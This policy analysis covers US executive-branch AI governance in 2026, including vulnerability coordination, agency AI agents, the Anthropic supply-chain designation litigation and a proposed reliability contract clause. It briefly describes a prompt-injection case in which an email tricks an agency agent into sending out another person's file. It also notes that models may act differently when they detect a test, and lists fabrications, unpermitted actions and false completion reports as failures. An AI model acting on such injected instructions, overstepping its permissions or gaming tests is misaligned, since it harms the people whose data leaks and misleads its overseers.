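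The argument for federal coordination is good when many products share the same code. No single company knows everyone who uses an open-source component, and its volunteer maintainers may receive the same report from twenty organisations running the same AI model. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. With AI, they can now write an attack within minutes of learning about it, so it helps if power companies and hospitals are ready to install the patch when it comes out. The government can contribute intelligence that software companies mostly lack about what foreign hackers are looking for.

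But much of the work does not need a federal office. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to keep reporting flaws first to whoever makes the software. He also thinks worries about false AI reports are somewhat outdated, because organisations have become much better at filtering them. Moussouris says that avoiding duplicate scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Industry has set up its own coordination projects, including Lightwell, Akrites and Athena, and the security executive Alex Stamos sees no need for the government to step in.

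Better coordination also can't make up for a shortage of people to write and install patches. If a maintainer has time for five repairs a week and receives fifty valid reports, a clearinghouse can help choose the five, but the other forty-five still wait. Gold Eagle is therefore most likely to be useful for ranking flaws and warning operators who wouldn't otherwise hear about them. Lorenc supports this role, which would take fewer analysts than checking every report.

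Critics also object to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain the choice. But Stamos notes that Congress gave the job of coordinating such warnings to CISA, which has since lost many of its staff. Lawfare has questioned whether even the National Cyber Director's office, which Congress created in 2021 to oversee cyber policy, has the right structure for AI risks. The White House has since said it is reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

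Trump could amend section 2(d) to put CISA in charge, limit Gold Eagle to flaws in widely shared code and infrastructure software, and require Gold Eagle to publish how many reports it receives and how long repairs take. Moussouris wants a baseline now because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped. None of this would need a new statute, but adding analysts at Carnegie Mellon would require money from CISA's existing budget for this kind of work or from Congress.

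### AI agents inside agencies

Agencies are also beginning to run their own AI agents, some for cyber defence. If an agent reads emails from the public and can open case files to answer them, an outsider could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to send back somebody else's file. CSIS describes attackers using similar hidden prompts to make AI defences reveal private information or work against their owner.

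Such an agent is part of a federal information system, so several general requirements already apply to it. Federal information security law requires the agency to choose protections from NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as giving each account only the access it needs and recording what it does. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires the agency to test an AI system before use and monitor it afterwards if the system significantly affects people's rights or safety. CISA's new directive requires timely patches to the software the agent runs on.

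The advice written specifically for AI is mostly optional. NIST is developing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue to AI systems, but an overlay doesn't bind an agency until OMB or the agency adopts it. The ten practices for AI agents from October are also voluntary. CISA's directive comes with optional advice too, such as checking within two hours of a flaw being listed whether it needs an urgent response, and saving a machine's memory before switching it off.

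The three-day deadline would do little about the hidden email instruction, because an agent's tendency to follow such instructions often has no CVE entry and no patch that reliably removes it. The agency can limit the damage by letting the agent open only the sender's own file, or by having an employee approve each reply.

CISA could require precautions like these in a new directive. Civilian agencies would have to list their AI agents, give each one its own account with narrow permissions, record its actions and name a person who can shut it down. The directive would have to implement an OMB policy, and M-25-21 and OMB's general circular on managing information could probably serve as the basis. The NSA would have to issue a matching directive for national security systems, perhaps using the baseline practices due under NSPM-11.

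One argument against such a directive is that it could slow the adoption of defensive agents, which CSIS wants agencies to adopt quickly. AI products also change so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to leave out rules about particular models or testing methods. But separate accounts, narrow permissions and activity records are ordinary security measures that an agency would need whichever model it used.

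### What bank regulators could require

Bank regulators have unusually broad powers, so banks are a useful test of how far regulators can go without Congress. The regulators might, for example, want every bank to meet a three-day deadline like CISA's.

Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set standards for banks' information systems. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also requires them to set standards for protecting customers' data. The three agencies could propose the deadline together, take comments and then adopt it. If a bank missed the deadline, its regulator could demand a plan to correct the failure. If the bank didn't carry out the plan, the regulator could issue an order and fine the bank for disobeying it.

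Small banks usually buy their main software from outside companies. The Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine the services these companies perform for banks, so regulators could check whether a supplier was making repairs on time. The agency that supervises credit unions had a similar power over outside suppliers, but it expired at the end of 2001 and only Congress can restore it.

Banks would reasonably object that a hurried patch can crash a payment system. The regulators could address this by accepting other protections, such as taking the affected machine off the internet until the bank has tested the patch. They should also not use Gold Eagle reports to find violations, since banks that expected punishment would stop reporting.

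So far, regulators have mostly relied on guidance. The OCC released a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI in November 2026, according to FedScoop, but such frameworks, unlike rules, are generally not binding. New York's financial regulator has recommended that companies consider whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. Banks are, however, already required to notify their federal regulator of serious incidents within 36 hours.

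Other regulators have narrower powers. The health department could tighten its security rule for electronic patient records, but that rule would not cover every hospital machine an attacker might disable. Federal regulators can approve compulsory security standards for the high-voltage electricity grid, but local distribution is mostly up to the states. A 2018 law requires larger water systems to assess their cyber risks. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, three states sued, a court paused the policy and the agency withdrew it. Setting minimum security standards for all water utilities would therefore probably require a new law.

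The same is true of a general duty on software makers to repair their products. A regulator can tell a bank to install a patch within three days, but it cannot make the company that sold the software write one.

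## Setting reliability conditions through government purchasing

An agency that buys software has more influence over the seller than a bank regulator has. Its contract can require the seller to repair the product, allow tests and accept less money if the product fails. The seller agrees because it wants the sale, so the president doesn't need a new power over private companies. Purchasing is therefore the executive branch's most direct way to demand reliable AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has also shown how harshly the government can use its buying power.

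### The purchasing statute and the vaccine mandate

An agency can specify what it wants to buy without a presidential order, but the president needs legal authority to require the same condition in contracts across the government. That authority comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which Congress passed to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying. Under 40 U.S.C. 121(a), the president may prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act.

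Courts require a link between such a purchasing policy and economy or efficiency. In 1979, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. It found a close enough link because lower prices would save the government money.

Biden tested the limits of this reasoning in September 2021, when he ordered that federal contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19. His lawyers argued that fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays and lower costs. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority under the Act. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets the president make the government's own buying more efficient, not the contractors' workforces. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that such an important decision needed clearer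 authorization from Congress. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but vacated its ruling after Biden withdrew the order in 2023, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. Appeals courts later also split over Biden's minimum wage for contractors.

A limit on how often a purchased AI system may fail should survive even the stricter rulings, because it concerns the product and helps agencies avoid wasting money on wrong answers. The link to saving money is weaker if a condition covers models the government does not buy, or how a developer manages its staff. A president who used purchasing to set rules for the whole industry would face the objections that defeated the vaccine mandate.

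### What civilian agencies must check

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 set the main requirements for civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An example is a system that helps decide disability claims. Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the system and train the staff who oversee it. People affected must have a way to appeal. If the system doesn't meet these requirements and the agency can't fix the problem, the agency must stop using it. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

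An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB. But M-25-21 also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives the officer a reason to want the system running.

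M-25-22 directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and move their data to another supplier. Neither memorandum sets a maximum failure rate. Each agency decides what rate is acceptable, which makes sense because the uses differ so much. However, an agency that doesn't put a limit in writing will find it hard to prove that a supplier's system fails too often.

In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI" in government. It required contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

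### The GSA clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. In March 2026, it proposed a standard clause for AI purchases that would have overridden sellers' commercial licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Companies objected that the clause was too broad, in part because it would have banned foreign AI components. GSA published a softer draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

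GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a "class deviation", an exception to its usual purchasing rules that it can apply without first completing a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says a formal rulemaking with public comment will follow.

The clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It leaves out contractors' back-office tools and products in which the model is incidental, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. For the systems it does cover, the contractor must:

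- give the agency commercially reasonable means to oversee the system, intervene and trace its actions;
- provide a summary of the steps the system recorded when it searched for information or acted as an agent;
- report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them.

The government may run its own automated tests for truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

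These rights are useful, but the clause's accuracy requirement is weak. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and indicate uncertainty, wording that comes from the order on "woke AI". If a model fabricates a medical record in one claim out of fifty, the agency can suspend it, but to establish a breach of this requirement, the agency would have to show that the contractor hadn't tried hard enough.

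Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) identifies another difficulty for the many contractors who build their products on somebody else's model. They may have to meet the clause's requirements even though they don't control that model. They need the developer to tell them about changes and incidents, so GSA's rules will reach some developers only through their customers' contracts.

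### What NSPM-11 requires of national security suppliers

Trump set a broader standard for the military and intelligence agencies. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The same section bans vendors from shutting off or changing that AI without approval.

The ban on shut-offs is easiest to meet when the agency runs its own copy of a model. If the agency uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, sometimes because of government action. Any agency using Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's public service in June would have lost access when the Commerce Department's licence requirement led the company to shut the model down.

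The ban can also reduce reliability. If a developer learns that a model is giving dangerous answers to military medics, the developer can't withdraw or repair it until officials approve, and the medics may keep using it in the meantime. An agency could avoid this by naming an official who must answer developers' warnings within hours and has the authority to switch the model off.

The duty in section 3(b) to end contracts with repeat offenders gives these requirements some force. Agency heads may end a contract for default, meaning the contractor broke it and may owe damages, or for convenience, in which case the government normally pays for the work done so far. They must personally report any waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. But the memorandum does not say how many failures make the "pattern of conduct" that calls for termination. The policies in section 2 also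 cover ideological bias and censorship, so a company could lose a contract for reasons unrelated to whether its product works.

It is unclear how much of the follow-up work the agencies have finished. The Secretary of War was supposed to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September, but no update appears to be public, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. It requires realistic testing and, for certain weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update might radically change the American approach. Tan, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), argued for a more modest revision of the definitions, which people still disagree about.

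A policy on governing AI in national security systems was also due on 3 September, under section 3(c). It was meant to follow M-25-21 where appropriate, which could extend the testing of high-impact AI to classified work. The assurance strategy under section 5(e) and the standard testing methods under section 5(f) were due a month later. Both required White House review before publication, so agencies could have met the deadline without publishing anything. Section 5(d) directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable, but sets no deadline and provides no money.

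In a related instruction not issued under NSPM-11, the Pentagon has required its software teams since 8 September to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve AI-made changes to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### How Anthropic became a "supply chain risk"

The dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

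That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

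On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

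Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

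| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
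| Current effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### The arguments in the two courts

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it has no access to the models once they are on the Pentagon's systems and that the models cannot change on their own. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. The government said it could no longer trust a supplier that had questioned how the military used Claude and attacked the Pentagon in the press.

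Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and that the Pentagon could simply end the contract. An email from the Pentagon also helped the company's case. On 4 March, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence and an explanation to Congress of why milder measures would not work.

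But the judge rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop buying from it, because the company had not supported that argument well enough. Her ruling also left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to pause the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two judges at the May hearing worried about how unpredictable AI models are, and that one called Claude a "fundamental black box".

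Those two judges formed the majority in September and held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of section 4713 by training it not to perform certain tasks. They read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

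Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the others on the list. She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. A group including the former CIA director Leon Panetta supports a rehearing, while a think tank aligned with Trump opposes one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

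### Using a security power in a dispute over permitted uses

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can lawfully use section 4713 in a dispute over how it may use a product. The full court could still overturn that ruling.

The Pentagon's best argument is that its subcontractors can expose it to terms it never signed. A defence company may build Claude into planning software that it sells to the military. If the model then refuses a lawful task during an operation, the commander suffers the consequences. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

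The Pentagon could address this risk in its contracts with defence companies by requiring models that perform a listed set of tasks, and testing those tasks before accepting the software. A designation is faster and covers more products, but it doesn't make the remaining models more predictable. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so excluding one supplier does little if the concern is that nobody can fully predict these models.

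The broad reading of section 4713 may also discourage companies from being honest about their products. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude in autonomous weapons partly because it judged Claude not reliable enough for them, which a buyer should want to know. If such a warning can contribute to a designation that makes a company lose its defence customers, other developers have a reason to promise that their models are fit for every use.

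Ordinary features could now count as risks too. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, because the company could "deny" the government access. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. Contractors already have to work out what the ban covers. It applies to work done "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and it is not obvious whether that includes using an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

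### A contract clause with a failure threshold

A reliability clause would let the agency and the supplier settle such questions before anyone depends on the system. GSA could add one to its existing terms through another class deviation, and Trump could order OMB to require it for high-impact uses by amending M-25-22. National security agencies could adopt the same clause under section 2(c) of NSPM-11. In outline, it might read:

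1. **Tasks.** The order lists the tasks the system must perform and the conditions under which it must perform them. The supplier lists the uses for which it considers the system unreliable.
2. **Critical failure.** A critical failure is an invented fact that could change a decision, an action the system had no permission to take, or a false report that it has finished its work. An open refusal counts only if the task is on the agreed list.
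3. **Acceptance.** The system must show a critical failure rate below 1 in 1,000 tasks. It passes if it completes 3,000 test tasks without a critical failure.
4. **Monitoring.** Each quarter, the agency checks a random sample of 3,000 completed tasks. Eight or more critical failures are a breach.
5. **Remedy.** After a breach, the agency suspends the affected use and withholds payment for it. The supplier has 30 days to correct the problem and pass the test again before the agency may end the order.
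6. **Changes.** The supplier gives notice of a new version and keeps the old one available until the new one passes.

A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a pass is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. In the quarterly sample, a system at the limit would have three failures on average and would have eight or more only about 1% of the time. If its failure rate quadrupled, it would have eight or more about 91% of the time.

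The test tasks should come from the agency's past work, and staff should mix them in with current work where they can, since models may behave differently when they detect a test. The calculation is also valid only if the sample resembles the work the system will do later. An agency that tests a claims system on simple cases learns little about how it will handle the hardest ones.

### Whether the clause costs too much

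Suppose a specialist needs five minutes to check each answer and costs $100 an hour. The acceptance test would take 250 hours and cost $25,000, and a year of quarterly checks would add $100,000. The $125,000 total is about 1% of a $10 million order but more than 40% of a $300,000 one. The full clause therefore suits large orders for high-impact uses. For small orders, GSA could test a common product once and share the results, though each agency would still need to check its own unusual tasks.

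A stricter threshold costs more to verify. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the agency would have to check 30,000 tasks without finding a failure, which would cost $250,000. That may be worthwhile for a system that recommends drug doses, but not for one that sorts letters.

Suppliers could fairly complain that the acceptance test would often reject systems that meet the requirement. A system that fails once in 3,000 tasks has a third of the failure rate the clause allows, yet it would pass only about 37% of the time. The clause could let the supplier choose a longer test of about 6,300 tasks with up to two failures allowed. This would give the agency the same confidence and raise that system's chance of passing to about 65%, but it would double the cost of checking.

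The agency should also measure its own staff's error rate before setting a limit. If experienced employees make a critical error in 1 claim out of 200, a limit of 1 in 1,000 could exclude a system that makes fewer critical errors than they do.

### Whether suppliers would leave

Some companies might refuse the clause and sell only to private customers. Anthropic was willing to risk a $200 million agreement over two restrictions, so developers don't always put federal sales first. A contractor that builds on another company's model might leave the federal market because it would be promising a failure rate for a model it cannot repair.

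Losing access to federal work can be expensive, however. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It also expected to lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Those estimates were for a ban that went much further than cancelling a single contract, but they suggest that the leading developers have reason to negotiate.

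The clause should be acceptable to suppliers. It could keep GSA's 25% limit on the supplier's liability for removal costs and excuse failures that the agency causes by using the system outside the agreed conditions. It could also let a contractor that doesn't control its model replace the model instead of repairing it. Agencies should introduce the threshold in a few orders from competing suppliers, because a standard that only one company accepts would leave the government dependent on it.

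Suppliers would also want assurance that listing a system's weaknesses will not be held against them. The agency can agree that such a list is not a breach of contract or part of a "pattern of conduct" under NSPM-11. But it probably can't waive the Secretary of War's power under section 4713 by contract, so a cautious supplier may list fewer weaknesses while the September ruling stands.

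## Whether a president could require testing without Congress

Contract terms can't bind a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government. Suppose a president instead ordered that no company may release a frontier model in the United States until a federal agency has tested it. The order would apply to every developer, including one with no federal contracts or foreign customers.

EO 14409 does not rule out a president requiring testing without Congress. The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only that section, and a later order could drop it. Section 5 of the Federal Register text also preserves agencies' authority under other laws. But the president would need a law that lets him impose the requirement on private companies. The idea has had some support inside the administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA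 drug", according to Just Security.

Some critics think Trump already has a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also thought the administration might have created a de facto "FDA for AI". Still, a developer can lawfully refuse a request, but would need a court to release it from an order that appeared valid.

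### The best case for the order

The most promising statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" many transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Government lawyers could build their argument in five steps:

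1. Foreign hackers can use frontier models against American networks, so uncontrolled releases add to a threat from abroad. Barack Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and a president could declare another about AI.
2. A developer that releases a model online does business with foreigners.
3. If the president may prohibit that business, he may also allow it on condition that the government tests the model first.
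4. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in June, so a condition on foreign access can in practice govern the whole release.
5. For a developer with only American customers, the president could use the Defense Production Act to steer scarce chips towards companies that accept testing.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, supports part of this argument. It suggests that the president might use IEEPA to require American laboratories to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. It also describes the chip idea, but calls it a more aggressive use of the Defense Production Act than any before.

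The first step is the easiest to defend, because judges rarely question a president's decision to declare an emergency. The fourth step is weaker than it was in June, because a developer that checks its users' nationality can release a model only to Americans. The fifth step would turn a power to direct supplies into a power to license a product, and it would not stop a developer that already had enough chips.

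IEEPA also excludes personal communications, information and "informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts relied on these exclusions when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as information, but the answers it gives users seem very much like information.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, conclude that the president probably cannot force laboratories into a review. They quickly dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 as sources of that power. During an emergency, section 606(c) of the 1934 act lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The section describes equipment suitable for use as a navigational aid, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a data centre.

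### The earlier use of IEEPA for cloud customers

Biden used IEEPA for a much more limited purpose in EO 14110. According to his message to Congress, printed with the order, he was imposing record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a powerful model with possible uses in hacking. The proposal built on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office.

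According to the Institute for Law & AI, this caused much less controversy than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Every transaction it covered had a foreign party, and the government asked only for records. The testing order would also cover domestic sales, such as one from a Californian developer to an Ohio hospital, and would block them until officials had finished testing.

### What the tariff ruling implies

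On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. It held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" importation does not include imposing tariffs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had found this power in IEEPA (SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026)).

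The six justices reached this result for different reasons. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled what counts as vast significance.

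The holding leaves some room for a testing order. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* (2026) explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. A testing requirement raises no revenue and is a fairly ordinary form of regulation. The government could therefore hope for votes from the three justices in the majority who did not rely on the doctrine, and from the three dissenters, who read IEEPA broadly enough to allow tariffs.

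Roberts's reasoning is less helpful to the president. He wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" and that the doctrine can still apply when foreign affairs are involved, Reason (2026) reports. He also considered the breadth and history of the power Trump claimed, according to Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* (2026). Control over every frontier release would be a very broad power, and the cloud-records plan is a weak precedent for it.

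A justice who rejected the doctrine would still have to find a foreign interest in the Ohio hospital's purchase. The tariffs concerned goods crossing the border, and the dissenters who were willing to trust a president on foreign trade might not trust one on a sale between two American parties.

### Youngstown and Loper Bright

If no statute covers the order, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He argued that troops needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion:

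| What Congress has done | President's power | When the testing order would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | If IEEPA or another statute covers the release |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | If no statute settles the matter |
| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | Weakest | If the order controls information that Congress excluded from IEEPA |

For most domestic releases, the order would probably fall in the second category. Congress has considered bills on frontier models without passing them, which is only weak evidence that it opposes testing. But the president's claim would be hard to distinguish from Truman's, since both involve private companies at home and a product the military needs. The Court did not let Truman run the steel mills in wartime, so it is unlikely to let a president hold back commercial software on constitutional authority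 alone.

The government also can no longer count on courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges generally did so for forty years, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If the Commerce Department said that renting access to a model was an "export", or that a chatbot's answers were not "information", judges would consider its reasons but decide the meaning for themselves. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency, so the outcome depends even more on how clearly the statute is written.

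### Public comment and free speech

The president can sign an order without inviting public comment. An agency that turned the order into binding rules for developers would usually have to invite comment, and it would have to explain its choice of threshold and tests. The law makes exceptions to the comment requirement for military and foreign affairs functions and for good cause, such as an emergency that leaves no time for comment. A ban on one dangerous release might qualify, but a permanent testing system for the whole industry probably would not, at least once the first emergency had passed.

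Secrecy would make this harder. Companies can't comment usefully on a classified threshold, and a court may not accept a rule that the agency has barely explained.

Even a valid statute would not resolve every First Amendment objection. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. Courts have also held that source code can be protected speech.

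Model weights may be different from source code because they are numbers that control what a computer does, and nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. The institute therefore thinks the government has a stronger case for restricting weights than for restricting source code, though the question is unsettled. The government's case is also stronger when a company sells access to a model on its own servers, because the company is running a service and not publishing the weights. But the company could answer that the model's output is speech and that its customers have a right to receive it.

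The details of the order would affect whether it survived in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, an order that let officials take as long as they liked would almost certainly fail. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made the restricted models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Such vagueness would also weaken the order legally, because vague standards let officials punish a company for its opinions. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how the law could restrict dangerous AI, adds that approval systems may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair procedures before the government takes something away.

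The order would probably fail if it applied to every release. It would have a better chance if it covered only foreign access to models with specified hacking abilities, expired for each model after 30 days, and let the developer appeal immediately. However, that version would still allow American criminals to use an untested model.

### Whether an order can override state AI laws

Trump has also tried to use his powers to remove rules that states impose on AI companies. Under the Constitution, a federal statute or valid agency rule overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on such authority.

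In EO 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to look for other ways to get rid of state laws he considered "onerous". The order itself did not invalidate any, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) confirms. It told the Attorney General to set up a group of lawyers to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered worst. It also threatened states' access to leftover federal broadband money, about $21 billion according to the Mondaq article. The president's power to add conditions to grants is also doubtful, because the Constitution gives Congress control over spending.

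The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force planned to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. Trump has kept his own framework for frontier models voluntary, which weakens the second argument because there is very little federal law for the states to contradict. A binding federal testing rule, if lawful, would give the task force a much better case.

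The campaign has had some results. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law on AI discrimination. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February, the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier models, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce it.

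Other states ignored the pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of the technology trade group CCIA. The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reports that Minnesota banned tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into nude ones, and that when xAI sued, the Justice Department sided with the company. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's proposed statement would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

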